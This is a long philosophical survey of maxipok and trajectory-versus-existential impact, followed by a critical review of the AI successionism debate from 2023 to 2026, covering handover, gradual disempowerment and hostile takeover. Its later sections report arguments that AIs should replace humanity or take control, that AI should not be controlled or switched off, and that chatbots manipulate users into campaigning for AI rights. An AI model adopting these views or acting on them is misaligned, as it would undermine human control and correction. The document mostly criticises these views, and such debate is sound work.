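If potential is expected value, people can increase it without making catastrophe any less likely. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, use this point against maxipok. They compare an action with a baseline in which the agent simply wastes the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 stands for the baseline and 1 for the action. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, then:

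overall impact = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The term (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀) is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe.

In the main example, small terrorist groups will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If a future in which humanity survives without the government has a value of 1, the government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so its overall impact is −0.04. Following Maxipok would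 still mean choosing the government, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

The example shows that the probability of avoiding catastrophe is not the only thing that matters, but it does not show that world government would be a mistake. The government would be worth having if the risk were above 5 per cent, and at 20 per cent its overall impact would be +0.15. The result also depends on the danger lasting for only one century. If the 1 per cent risk would return in each of the next ten centuries without the government, humanity's chance of surviving all ten would be about 90 per cent, and forming the government would be the better choice.

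MacAskill believes that trajectory impact could be much the larger of the two. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If we treat these limits as exact figures, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Raising the quality of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

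These figures compare complete solutions to two problems, and nobody can provide either. MacAskill thinks it is less clear how to improve the quality of the distant future, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He therefore claims only that improving the future is a priority of roughly the same order as ensuring survival.

The pessimistic figure of 10 per cent may seem strange for a world that has avoided disaster. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in MacAskill's collection *Better Futures* (2025), describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free, wonderfully happy and at peace, and animals hardly suffer. It argues that even this future could contain a flaw that destroyed most of its value without anyone noticing. For example, people might own conscious software or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. They might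 also give digital minds the vote and then lose control of society to them, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Or the population might be far too small, since on the total view a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a solar system of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 80 per cent on each of five factors would then have only 33 per cent of the maximum value. If each factor independently took a random value between 0 and 1, the average would be about 3 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the factors being independent, since a society wise enough to get one right may get the others right too. If all five factors always had the same random value, the average would be about 17 per cent.

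*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model multiplies positive numbers and so can never give a negative value, although the future could easily be worse than nothing. It adds that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth so little compared with the best that improving it would be astronomically more important than survival, even if success was extremely unlikely. This may be a reason to distrust the model, because each added factor makes its results more extreme and nobody knows how many factors there are.

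### All or nothing

Maxipok would still be a good guide if futures of middling worth were very unlikely. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call the corresponding assumption Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one near zero value and one at some high value, and that no action can move the future outside them. The only important thing we could influence would then be which cluster the future falls into. MacAskill and Assadi examine three arguments for Dichotomy.

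Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge on the best path over time, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might then be bound to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might discover what is morally best and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments because he suspects they would change his mind.

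A more economic version is that people eventually run out of things to want for themselves. Suppose someone's satisfaction is the logarithm of what they spend on themselves plus a thousandth of what they spend on doing good. They will spend 1,000 units on themselves and everything above that on doing good. If they have a million units, 99.9 per cent will go to moral aims, even though they care about those aims only weakly. But MacAskill and Assadi observe that some selfish wishes do not run out. A person may want to live as long as possible or collect star systems as a hobby, and if many people want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People with moral aims can also be wrong about morality, and might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a god who does not exist.

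Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. A simple theory with such a limit adds up everyone's welfare and then applies a function that flattens out, so that extra happiness matters less and less. If the limit is low enough, almost any decent future will come close to it. This fits common sense about gambles, since few people would trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. An upper limit also avoids fanaticism, because no outcome can be valuable enough to justify a serious sacrifice for a tiny chance of achieving it.

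This supports Dichotomy only if the limit is low enough that most surviving civilisations approach it, but high enough that the present world has not. Bounded theories have two further problems. They make the value of helping someone today depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt or are on distant planets. And if the universe already contains a vast population, humans can make only a small difference to the total. The value curve is almost straight over so small a range, so the theory would have much the same practical implications as an unbounded one.

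MacAskill and Assadi's strongest objection is that if goodness has a limit and badness does not, a future of widespread torture could be far worse than any utopia is good. Even if a wonderful society ten times the size is not nearly ten times better, it is hard to believe that a hell ten times the size is not nearly ten times worse. They estimate that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, even a 1 in 10²² chance that somebody would fill those systems with misery would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Beings with terrible lives might usually choose to end them, but they could do so only if those in power allowed it. A theory that limits goodness but not badness therefore supports extinction more readily than it supports maxipok.

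The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use "valorium". On a hedonist theory, it might be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is more than a thousand times better than what people would otherwise produce, a civilisation that does not aim at it achieves less than a thousandth of the value it could.

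Some people's reports suggest that the most intense experiences can be far better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness increase roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount, and there is some evidence that pleasure follows the same pattern. Most people would probably also choose ten years as good as the best moments of their lives over three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral life. Three days is less than a thousandth of ten years, so this suggests that they do not consider the best possible experience a thousand times better than the best they have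 known.

Human choices may be poor evidence about what other beings could feel. MacAskill and Assadi point out that humans did not evolve to be happy. A person can die within minutes, but nothing they do in that time could improve their reproductive prospects by a comparable amount, which would explain why terrible pain is easier to produce than great joy. Designed minds might not share this imbalance. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about valorium, and it would be rash to base a general rule for action on it.

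### Divided resources and divided opinion

Even if valorium is real, different groups may control different parts of space. If those who produce it have 30 per cent of the resources and the rest produce little of value, the future will achieve about 30 per cent of what is possible. The same reasoning applies to any other share, so nothing here makes a future near either end of the scale especially likely. MacAskill and Assadi add that people could influence these shares before they settle space, for instance by giving better moral outlooks slightly more representation when governments divide it.

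This argument could also support maxipok. If there were millions of independent groups, good and bad choices might average out, and nearly every surviving future would have about the same value. Surviving until the division would then matter most, as maxipok implies. But this works only if nobody can shift the average beforehand, and a treaty could do that by denying all the groups some important good or exposing them all to the same bad influence.

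Uncertainty also makes intermediate values more likely. Someone who gives equal credence to a theory on which futures are all or nothing and a theory on which their value varies smoothly should not be confident that the future falls into two clusters. A defender of Dichotomy can reply that the all-or-nothing theory should have more weight because more is at stake if it is true. But the same reasoning favours theories with ever higher stakes. If a person gives extra weight to an unlikely theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest, they should give even more weight to a theory on which it is a hundred thousand times better, unless they consider that theory at least a hundred times less probable. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this gives too much influence to whichever theory has the highest stakes.

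### Whether early effects last

A supporter of maxipok can give up Dichotomy and argue that nothing except a catastrophe has permanent effects. Dictatorships fall and moral fashions change, so the 5 per cent loss under the world government might disappear after a few centuries. If all effects except extinction fade in this way, trajectory impact is negligible.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would instead support the principle of maximising the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. Under that principle, preventing an AI takeover would not be a priority even if the AI killed everyone, because its civilisation would still have originated with humans. Anyone who thinks it matters what kind of successor replaces humanity must therefore believe that at least some differences between civilisations last.

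They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to make lasting differences much more likely. A digital system assigned to enforce a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and compare its goals with the original version to check for changes. This would remove some of the usual reasons institutions decay, such as the deaths of their founders, but perhaps not all of them, since a machine that kept the wording of its goals could come to interpret them differently as it learned more.

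Settling space could have a similar effect. MacAskill and Assadi think a group that occupied a star system might be able to hold it against much richer attackers, both because of the distances and because the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The original division of star systems would then last indefinitely. Shorter-lived events could also matter if they affected who was in power at the right moment. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and so still be in power when AGI arrives. They think humanity is at least as likely this century to enter a state it can hardly ever leave as it is to die out.

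Greaves and Tarsney are more doubtful. They distinguish minimal longtermism, which recommends spending significantly more on risks from advanced technology, from expansive longtermism, which makes three larger claims:

- There are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, and reducing these risks is only the clearest example.
- Effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly all decisions, including ordinary ones.
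- This would remain true for decades even if humanity devoted over half of the world's income to the far future.

Greaves and Tarsney consider the case for the minimal version much more robust. Extinction has an obvious mechanism that makes it permanent, whereas improvements to values and institutions do not. People with opposing aims have also been trying to change them for thousands of years, so another attempt may achieve little, and any estimate of its long-term benefit would rest on subjective guesses. They suggest that one should perhaps begin by assuming that a given choice hardly affects humanity's long-term prospects, and depart from this only slightly if the evidence is weak.

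Their argument for caution is strong when people want to improve the world's morals in general. It is weaker for decisions about AGI or space, where MacAskill and Assadi describe a mechanism. But even then, someone would have to know both which decision was better and which would last.

The argument for basing everyday decisions on the far future is that almost everything affects some variable with long-term consequences. A nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive, which might slightly raise economic growth. Greaves and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive, because it depends on whether the stakes are astronomical or merely large. The same uncertainty affects how much humanity should spend on reducing existential risk. They assume diminishing returns and current spending of about 0.001 per cent of world income. If an extra dollar spent on existential risk does ten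 times as much good as one spent on people in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is below 1 per cent of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71 per cent. They think a society that lived on rice and beans to fund safety research would be unstable because of human psychology. They also think that once direct work on safety is well funded, the most effective measures may be ones that also help people now, such as better education and government.

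### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which a single counterexample does not refute. "Look both ways before crossing" is good advice even though it wastes time on some roads. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the more exact principle that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to nearly the best at reducing existential risk. Someone could reject that principle and still think that following maxipok would usually do more good than following any other simple rule.

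To replace maxipok, they propose focusing on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. Examples include deciding what rights digital beings should have and how space should be governed. This approach is more accurate than maxipok if people can estimate such effects, but they must also judge which institutions will be best for an extremely long time. Maxipok requires less agreement, since rival governments that could cooperate against engineered pandemics would probably find it much harder to agree on which values should govern other galaxies.

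A defender of maxipok can also rely on a weaker assumption than Dichotomy, namely that most permanent mistakes would destroy more than nine-tenths of the future's value. Such mistakes would be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok already means avoiding them. Exceptions such as the world government would remain, though they might be rare. But nobody has shown that most permanent mistakes would destroy that much. Maxipok is also least reliable when people can gain safety by accepting a permanent change in who controls the future, and a proposal to replace humanity could offer that trade.

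### A successor worth 40 per cent

On MacAskill's scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Suppose successors permanently replace humanity and achieve 40 per cent of the attainable value. That future is worth 0.4, so getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 60 per cent chance of extinction. MacAskill counts the end of the human population as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces it, so this replacement is a form of survival. It still falls short of a "mostly-great" future, which must be worth more than 0.5.

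Greaves's definition makes the verdict depend on what people could have expected otherwise:

| Expected value before the replacement | Change when it happens | Verdict on Greaves's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the attainable value | Rises to four times as much | Eucatastrophe |
| 50% | Falls by a fifth | Neither |
| 90% | Falls by 56% | Catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, not if it is 90% |

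An optimist and a pessimist about humanity could therefore agree entirely about the successors' lives but still disagree about whether their arrival was a disaster. If potential instead meant the best future still possible, humanity would lose 60 per cent of it in every row, assuming that the best future had been open until the successors arrived.

Maxipok gives a cruder answer. Ord counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if very little potential remains afterwards, so a successor civilisation worth 40 per cent would probably be an acceptable outcome. Suppose that by keeping control humanity would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a future worth 90 per cent if it did. Under maxipok, handing over would still be the better choice, because it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 100 per cent. In MacAskill and Assadi's terms, handing over has an existential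 impact of +0.009 and a trajectory impact of −0.5. It would give up more than half of the expected value to remove a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe.

MacAskill's own rough figures reverse the conclusion. An 80 per cent chance of a future worth 0.1 has an expected value of 0.08, so guaranteed successors worth 0.4 would be five times better. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, keeping control is better than handing over to those successors only if the future humanity creates after surviving is worth more than 0.5 on average. Rejecting maxipok therefore does not by itself favour keeping humans in charge.

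MacAskill need not accept the exchange. He notes that one can think an outcome is better and still consider it wrong to choose it, for instance because of the risks to other people. He also thinks that people today have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that a civilisation was worth 40 per cent rather than 4. He therefore wants humanity not to commit itself to a particular vision but to reach "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still guide itself towards a near-best future. Ord's long reflection would be one form of it. Irreversibly replacing humanity would give up that ability to guide itself, unless the successors could continue the search.

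In practice the 40 per cent would be an average over uncertain outcomes. The successors might be certain to achieve 40 per cent, or they might have an even chance of achieving 80 per cent and an even chance of being unconscious and producing nothing of value. These prospects have the same expected value, so a commitment to either counts the same under Greaves's definition. They differ under maxipok, because the second carries a 50 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. People who want to keep humanity for its own sake, as Frick and Cohen do, would also have to decide whether the scale already includes the loss of humanity or whether to subtract it from the 40 per cent.

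## The dispute over AI as humanity's successor, 2023 to 2026

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial minds to replace humanity. Shiller had defended deliberate replacement in a philosophy journal, where he had room to answer objections. From 2023, several people who build AI or write about it took similar positions in talks, interviews and social media posts. They usually argue much more briefly than Shiller did, and they disagree about whether humans would survive.

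### Who holds the view

The most eminent successionist is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. In a 2023 talk he said that people should not resist succession. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that biological extinction was not the point, because humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". A later interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity if they no longer liked having humans around. He replied, in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That may be true, but most people object to killing because of the victims, and that objection doesn't depend on DNA being sacred.

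Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, organises symposiums on what he calls the "worthy successor". One was held in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to an article excerpted on the Center for Genetics and Society's website. Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. His main criteria are that it should be conscious and that it should keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls this expanding stock of powers "potentia". His definition doesn't require humans to die out, only that they give up control, but Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes him to mean that humanity should create a superior species and then step aside.

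A third group calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, argues that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. He has written that the movement has no particular loyalty to biological life.

Other statements are harder to classify. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly considers it prejudiced to favour humans over digital minds, but the evidence is mainly other people's accounts of private conversations. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Musk's sentence leaves open what should happen to the bootloader afterwards. Torres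 (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers understood him to mean that machines should replace humans, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image in a 2017 blog post, but for an outcome he wanted to avoid. He guessed that humans would either start digital intelligence and then fade away as a branch of the evolutionary tree, or find a way to merge with it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* takes the merger to mean that everyone becomes a digital mind and concludes that Altman's best case is human extinction. Altman has said he would love to have his brain uploaded. But he called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of merging, and his milder examples included electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot.

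Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that journalists who write about successionists overlook a much larger number of people who reject the label but still want posthumans to take over from our species. These people want to become those posthumans themselves. If nobody remained biologically human, the species would end whether people were transformed or replaced. But on Bostrom's account of gradual enhancement, a person who merges with a machine may survive, unlike someone a machine replaces. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, similarly denies that transhumanism and hostility to humanity are two aspects of the same thing.

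### The argument that succession is inevitable

Three arguments recur in these statements, often within a few sentences of one another: succession will happen anyway, the successors would be better than humans, and they would be humanity's children.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil clearly state the view that technological development is inevitable. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Their claim is about technology, and it would take a further argument to conclude that the end of humanity is also inevitable.

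Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would not show that it is good. Everyone alive will die, but it does not follow that doctors should hasten death. Verdon describes a tendency to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, but a forest fire does this too, so the tendency alone does not make anything worth promoting. Some people consider succession inevitable but do not welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He said that this was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could stop it now and that it was better than everyone dying.

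The claim that succession is inevitable is better used as a reason to care what the successors are like. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human future is worth 1, the default successors are worth 0.1, and the chance of succession is 90 per cent. The expected value is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Either improving the successors to 0.2 or cutting the chance of succession to 80 per cent would raise it to 0.28. Somebody who thinks succession very likely therefore has a good reason to work on better successors, but no reason to make them arrive sooner. Resistance would be pointless only if the chance were exactly 100 per cent, and even then a delay could let billions of people live out their lives.

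### The argument that successors would be better

Shapiro, who once believed in replacement but no longer does, gives a sympathetic account of this argument. He borrows three stages of life from the physicist Max Tegmark: most organisms depend on their genes for nearly everything they do, humans can also learn and pass on what they know, and machines could redesign their hardware as well as their software. Shapiro sees no scientific or engineering reason why humans must always be superior to machines.

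This supports a claim about what machines could do, but it does not show that it would be good for them to exist in our place. A machine can be more adaptable than a person without having a life that is worth anything to it. Faggella's requirement of consciousness partly answers this objection, but his emphasis on growing power does not help, since a conqueror could have more power than his victims and use it badly.

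Faggella has also written of a being that would stand above man "as man is above rodents". Most people who think a human life is worth more than a mouse's still don't believe that humans should eliminate mice. Even if a being that far above us is possible, the comparison supports giving it priority only if it and humans cannot both survive, so it depends on the premise about scarce resources that Shiller at least stated openly.

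Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a more practical objection in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He observes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen soon would be good. He also warns against mistaking an AI's persuasiveness for moral insight. Some personas of ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot few people would want to run the world, had already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. If a weak system can do this, then even if many people sincerely believed that a later system deserved to take over, their belief would be poor evidence that it did.

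A successionist can accept all of this and ask only that people keep the possibility open. If someone spent fifty years among artificial minds that were kinder and more thoughtful than any human, and came to consider them worthy heirs, it would be strange to dismiss that judgment because other machines are manipulative. It would be difficult, though, for that person to tell whether the minds really were worthy or had manipulated them into thinking so.

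### The argument that AIs are humanity's children

Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. Hardly any would, and he thinks people should be as reluctant to control AI. Moravec made a similar comparison earlier in *Mind Children*.

Comparing AIs to children is reasonable when deciding how to treat a conscious machine that already exists, but it gives weaker support for letting AI succeed humanity. Parents want their children to be free, but not to kill other people, and societies restrain adults who try. Parents also usually have several children, and a family would not be a success if one child flourished after killing the others. And parents cannot choose a child's values in advance, whereas the developers of an AI make choices that shape its values, whether or not they want this responsibility.

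In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs would be our descendants literally, rather than by analogy. He uses the definition from the general theory of natural selection, in which a descendant is a later thing that an earlier thing caused and that shares its tendency to cause similar things. Features can be passed on without DNA, as they long have been in human culture, and AIs are now inheriting nearly all of that culture that they can. Hanson adds that evolved creatures tend to be wary of coexisting rivals, even similar ones, and indulgent towards descendants, even different ones. He concludes that people who fear AI as a rival are wrong to class it as one.

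Hanson accepts that on this definition a novel is a descendant of its author, and so is a pebble that someone kicks. Meeting the definition therefore does not show that something matters morally. He recognises this, and says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. But an AI that ended the human line would do badly on the third of these criteria. The categories also overlap, since future AIs are descendants now but will live alongside humans as soon as someone builds them.

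One reader replied to Hanson that people care about particular people and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such. That is right about most people's motives, but it doesn't rule out someone forming the same kind of attachment to an artificial mind.

### Chosen successors and hostile ones

Warnings that AI might kill everyone and arguments for welcoming AI successors raise separate questions, though they may seem to be about the same event. In the 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, from whether it is a good successor, meaning that it would be reasonable to hand control to it. He pointed out that if AI systems spread through the universe and achieved their aims, this could be good either because they shared our preferences or because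 they flourished on their own terms in a way we could be glad of.

His question had practical importance because an unaligned AI that was a good successor might be easy to build, which would give humanity an alternative if it failed to solve alignment. But he worried that people would answer too generously, out of sympathy for machines that seemed to suffer or hope. Sympathy is a reason to treat a being well, which is much less than giving it the universe. He also explored whether reciprocity might justify a handover to minds that would have done the same for us if the roles had been reversed.

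Later writers have challenged different parts of this. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023), Barnett argued that an AI that did what people wanted would mostly serve their ordinary and often selfish wishes, so one cannot assume that an aligned future would be morally better than an unaligned one. In a series of essays in 2024, Carlsmith suggested that beings with different values could live together under norms of tolerance and respect for boundaries. If so, humans do not need to decide which side deserves everything. Faggella in effect answers yes to Christiano's question, since he thinks people should aim to create a "worthy successor".

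*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humans could lose control even if no AI gained it, for instance if automated systems disrupted the food supply. They could also keep control without directly controlling AI systems, as long as they still chose what they wanted and could get it. The paper contrasts sudden takeover with the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and others described in 2025, in which the economy, culture and governments stop responding to human preferences.

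| Outcome | Who chooses it | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Worthy successor | The people who build it, and perhaps everyone | They give up control and may die out |
| Merger | Individuals, at least in principle | They become partly or wholly digital |
| Handover | People, perhaps reluctantly | They live on under the rule of AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | They live on with less and less influence |
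| Hostile takeover | The AI | They die or lose power by force |

By November 2026, "handoverism" had become a name for the third of these. Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026) defines it as the idea that humanity will, or should, give AI control of its future gently and by choice. These are separate claims, and the laboratory worker Teslo quotes accepted only that humanity will do so. Teslo's own objection is that even the hopeful versions leave little room for people to determine their own lives. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people under a benevolent ruler might reliably get what they wanted and still have lost the power to decide their society's purpose.

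Who chooses humanity's successor is a separate question from how valuable that successor would be. People could deliberately hand the world to a machine that felt nothing, which would be a disaster even if no one meant harm. A machine that seized power could have an excellent life.

### One scenario under three views

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres applies the three families of views on extinction to a single hypothetical case. A superintelligence discovers physics that no human could understand, uses it to kill everyone on Earth over a week, and then uses the atoms of their bodies for its own purposes. Torres doubts that anything like this will happen, and asks only what would be bad about it.

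Before applying the three views, one has to decide whether humanity has died out at all. The machine that did the killing counts as humanity under Bostrom's definition, and it may under Greaves and MacAskill's. Torres describes such an event as closer to genocide than to the murder of everyone. The rest of the paper sets this possibility aside and assumes the machine has no moral value.

- On an equivalence view, only the suffering and the early deaths count. People struggle to feel the difference that large numbers make, and Torres suggests breaking a million deaths into ten groups of 100,000 to bring it home.
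- On a further-loss view, the deaths may be the smaller part. Torres quotes an article by Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage that calls the absence of future generations by far the worst thing about extinction.
- Most pro-extinctionists would condemn the killing but think the world better once it was over, because poverty, violence and disease would have gone with the people who suffered from them.

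Torres's assumption excludes the case successionists care about, in which the killer is conscious and its descendants live very well. An equivalence view would judge the week of killing no differently in this case, but the total view could rank the outcome above human survival. It is unclear from Sutton's remark about DNA which verdict he would accept.

Vilaça responded in 2026 with *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, which makes three complaints. The first is that Torres did not review what philosophers have written before claiming that they lack a robust framework for the subject. Vilaça found 259 texts on Google Scholar that mentioned both artificial superintelligence and a theoretical framework. This is weak evidence, because a text can mention both without discussing the ethics of extinction. But it is fair to ask for evidence of a gap, and Torres does rely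 on only two texts by Bostrom to represent transhumanism.

He also thinks Torres has fallen for what he and Agar call a charismatic extinction threat, one that attracts attention because it is vivid. He argues that people can worry about only so much and should divide their worry according to the evidence. This is sensible advice, but Torres had already expressed doubt about the scenario, and one can ask why an event would be bad even if it is unlikely. His last and strongest complaint is that Torres, in a footnote, associates Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal for artificial heirs with "digital eugenics". Elsewhere Torres describes digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. Lavazza and Vilaça do not want that. They suppose that humans are about to die out anyway and ask what could be saved.

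### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind. Her objection, unlike most, does not depend on showing that the successors would be worse than their supporters expect. She grants that it would be hard to justify defining moral value so that only biological humans count. But she also prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities, and would not have them killed or sterilised so that kinder, cleverer and happier people could take their place. She thinks successionists ask people to give up this preference entirely.

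She could accept a great deal of change through very gradual improvement, if each generation came from the last and approved of the next, much as humans came from apes. She contrasts this with apes who raise llamas for meat until the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and inherit the planet. The llamas may be better than the apes, but the apes have no reason to think of that future as their own. She also accepts that if extinction were nearly certain, it would be worth trying to build a good artificial successor.

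Critics can call this preference a prejudice, the same charge that Singer made against loyalty to humans and that Williams replied to. They can also deny that many people share the preference in the form Panickssery's argument needs. Some people may feel no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to artificial minds that grew up with today's books, jokes and arguments, and her reason would not apply to them.

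The family example has a limit, because people may favour their own children but may not prevent other families from having any. Panickssery's preference therefore gives her no obvious ground for stopping others from creating artificial heirs who would live alongside humans. Replacement is different because it requires the people who share her preference to give way too. Successionists sometimes point out that if humans may favour their own kind, artificial minds may favour theirs. That is consistent, but it is a better argument for dividing the available space than for giving it all to one side.

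### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why people might adopt it. He assumes that ideas spread more easily if they relieve mental discomfort, and he finds several sources of discomfort around AI. People who build it know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good. Many are sad that machines may soon surpass them at what they do best, or dread extinction and want to stop thinking about it. They may fear ending up on the wrong side of history, and they have learned from several centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better.

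A belief that replacement would be good relieves all of this, since it makes the builder a hero and the feared outcome a happy one. It could draw on ideas and precedents that already existed, including contempt for human failings, the successful campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, and the comparison of AIs to children. Kulveit thinks chatbots may now spread such ideas too, because a chatbot that convinces people it deserves moral concern is more likely to keep their support.

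This explanation is plausible, but even if correct, it would not refute successionism, since people can believe something true because it comforts them. The same method can also be applied to successionism's opponents. A preference for one's own kind has an evolutionary explanation at least as good as Kulveit's explanation for successionism, and Panickssery says that hers came from biology. In the comments on the essay, one reader complained that it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that one could write a very similar essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that readers find the general theory hard to follow without an example, but conceded that he could have used several.

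Kulveit's account predicts that successionism should appeal more to people the closer they are to the development of advanced AI, both in time and in their social circle. This could be tested, but he offers no measurements. If researchers found the pattern, they would still have to separate the effect of discomfort from the effect of knowing more about AI.

In her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel traces the history of the idea and argues that people need a new humanism to replace it before the successionists win. She describes successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it would be wrong even to align AI with human values if it might become our moral superior. On a Vox podcast, she and the host Sean Illing discussed how this vision borrows from older religious hopes of salvation and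 transcendence. As with Kulveit's account, this may help explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

The new humanism has to avoid a mistake made by earlier humanists, who, as a speaker in a related Vox interview concedes, wrongly denied that other living things had feelings, intelligence or moral standing. Correcting that mistake doesn't require giving up a special attachment to humans, though this can seem like the next step. Just as parents can care about other people's children without letting them replace their own, people can believe that pigs, octopuses and perhaps machines matter for their own sake and still want humans to continue.

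Humanists also need to say what they are defending. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* criticises the writer Adam Kirsch, who sympathises with humanism but finds it hard to refute people who expect humanity to end. If humanity in its present form is only a phase, as much modern science and religion suggest, then "humans should continue" may seem like asking to stop a process halfway. Panickssery's condition that each generation should approve of the next is a possible answer, because it lets the process continue but rules out a takeover from outside.

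### How many people agree

There is little direct evidence of how many people would welcome replacement, because surveys have mostly measured how likely respondents think a disaster is. In 2023, Katja Grace led a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer to one question, on the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", was 5 per cent. The answers don't show whether respondents regarded that outcome as a tragedy or as progress, and the question combined dying out with losing power.

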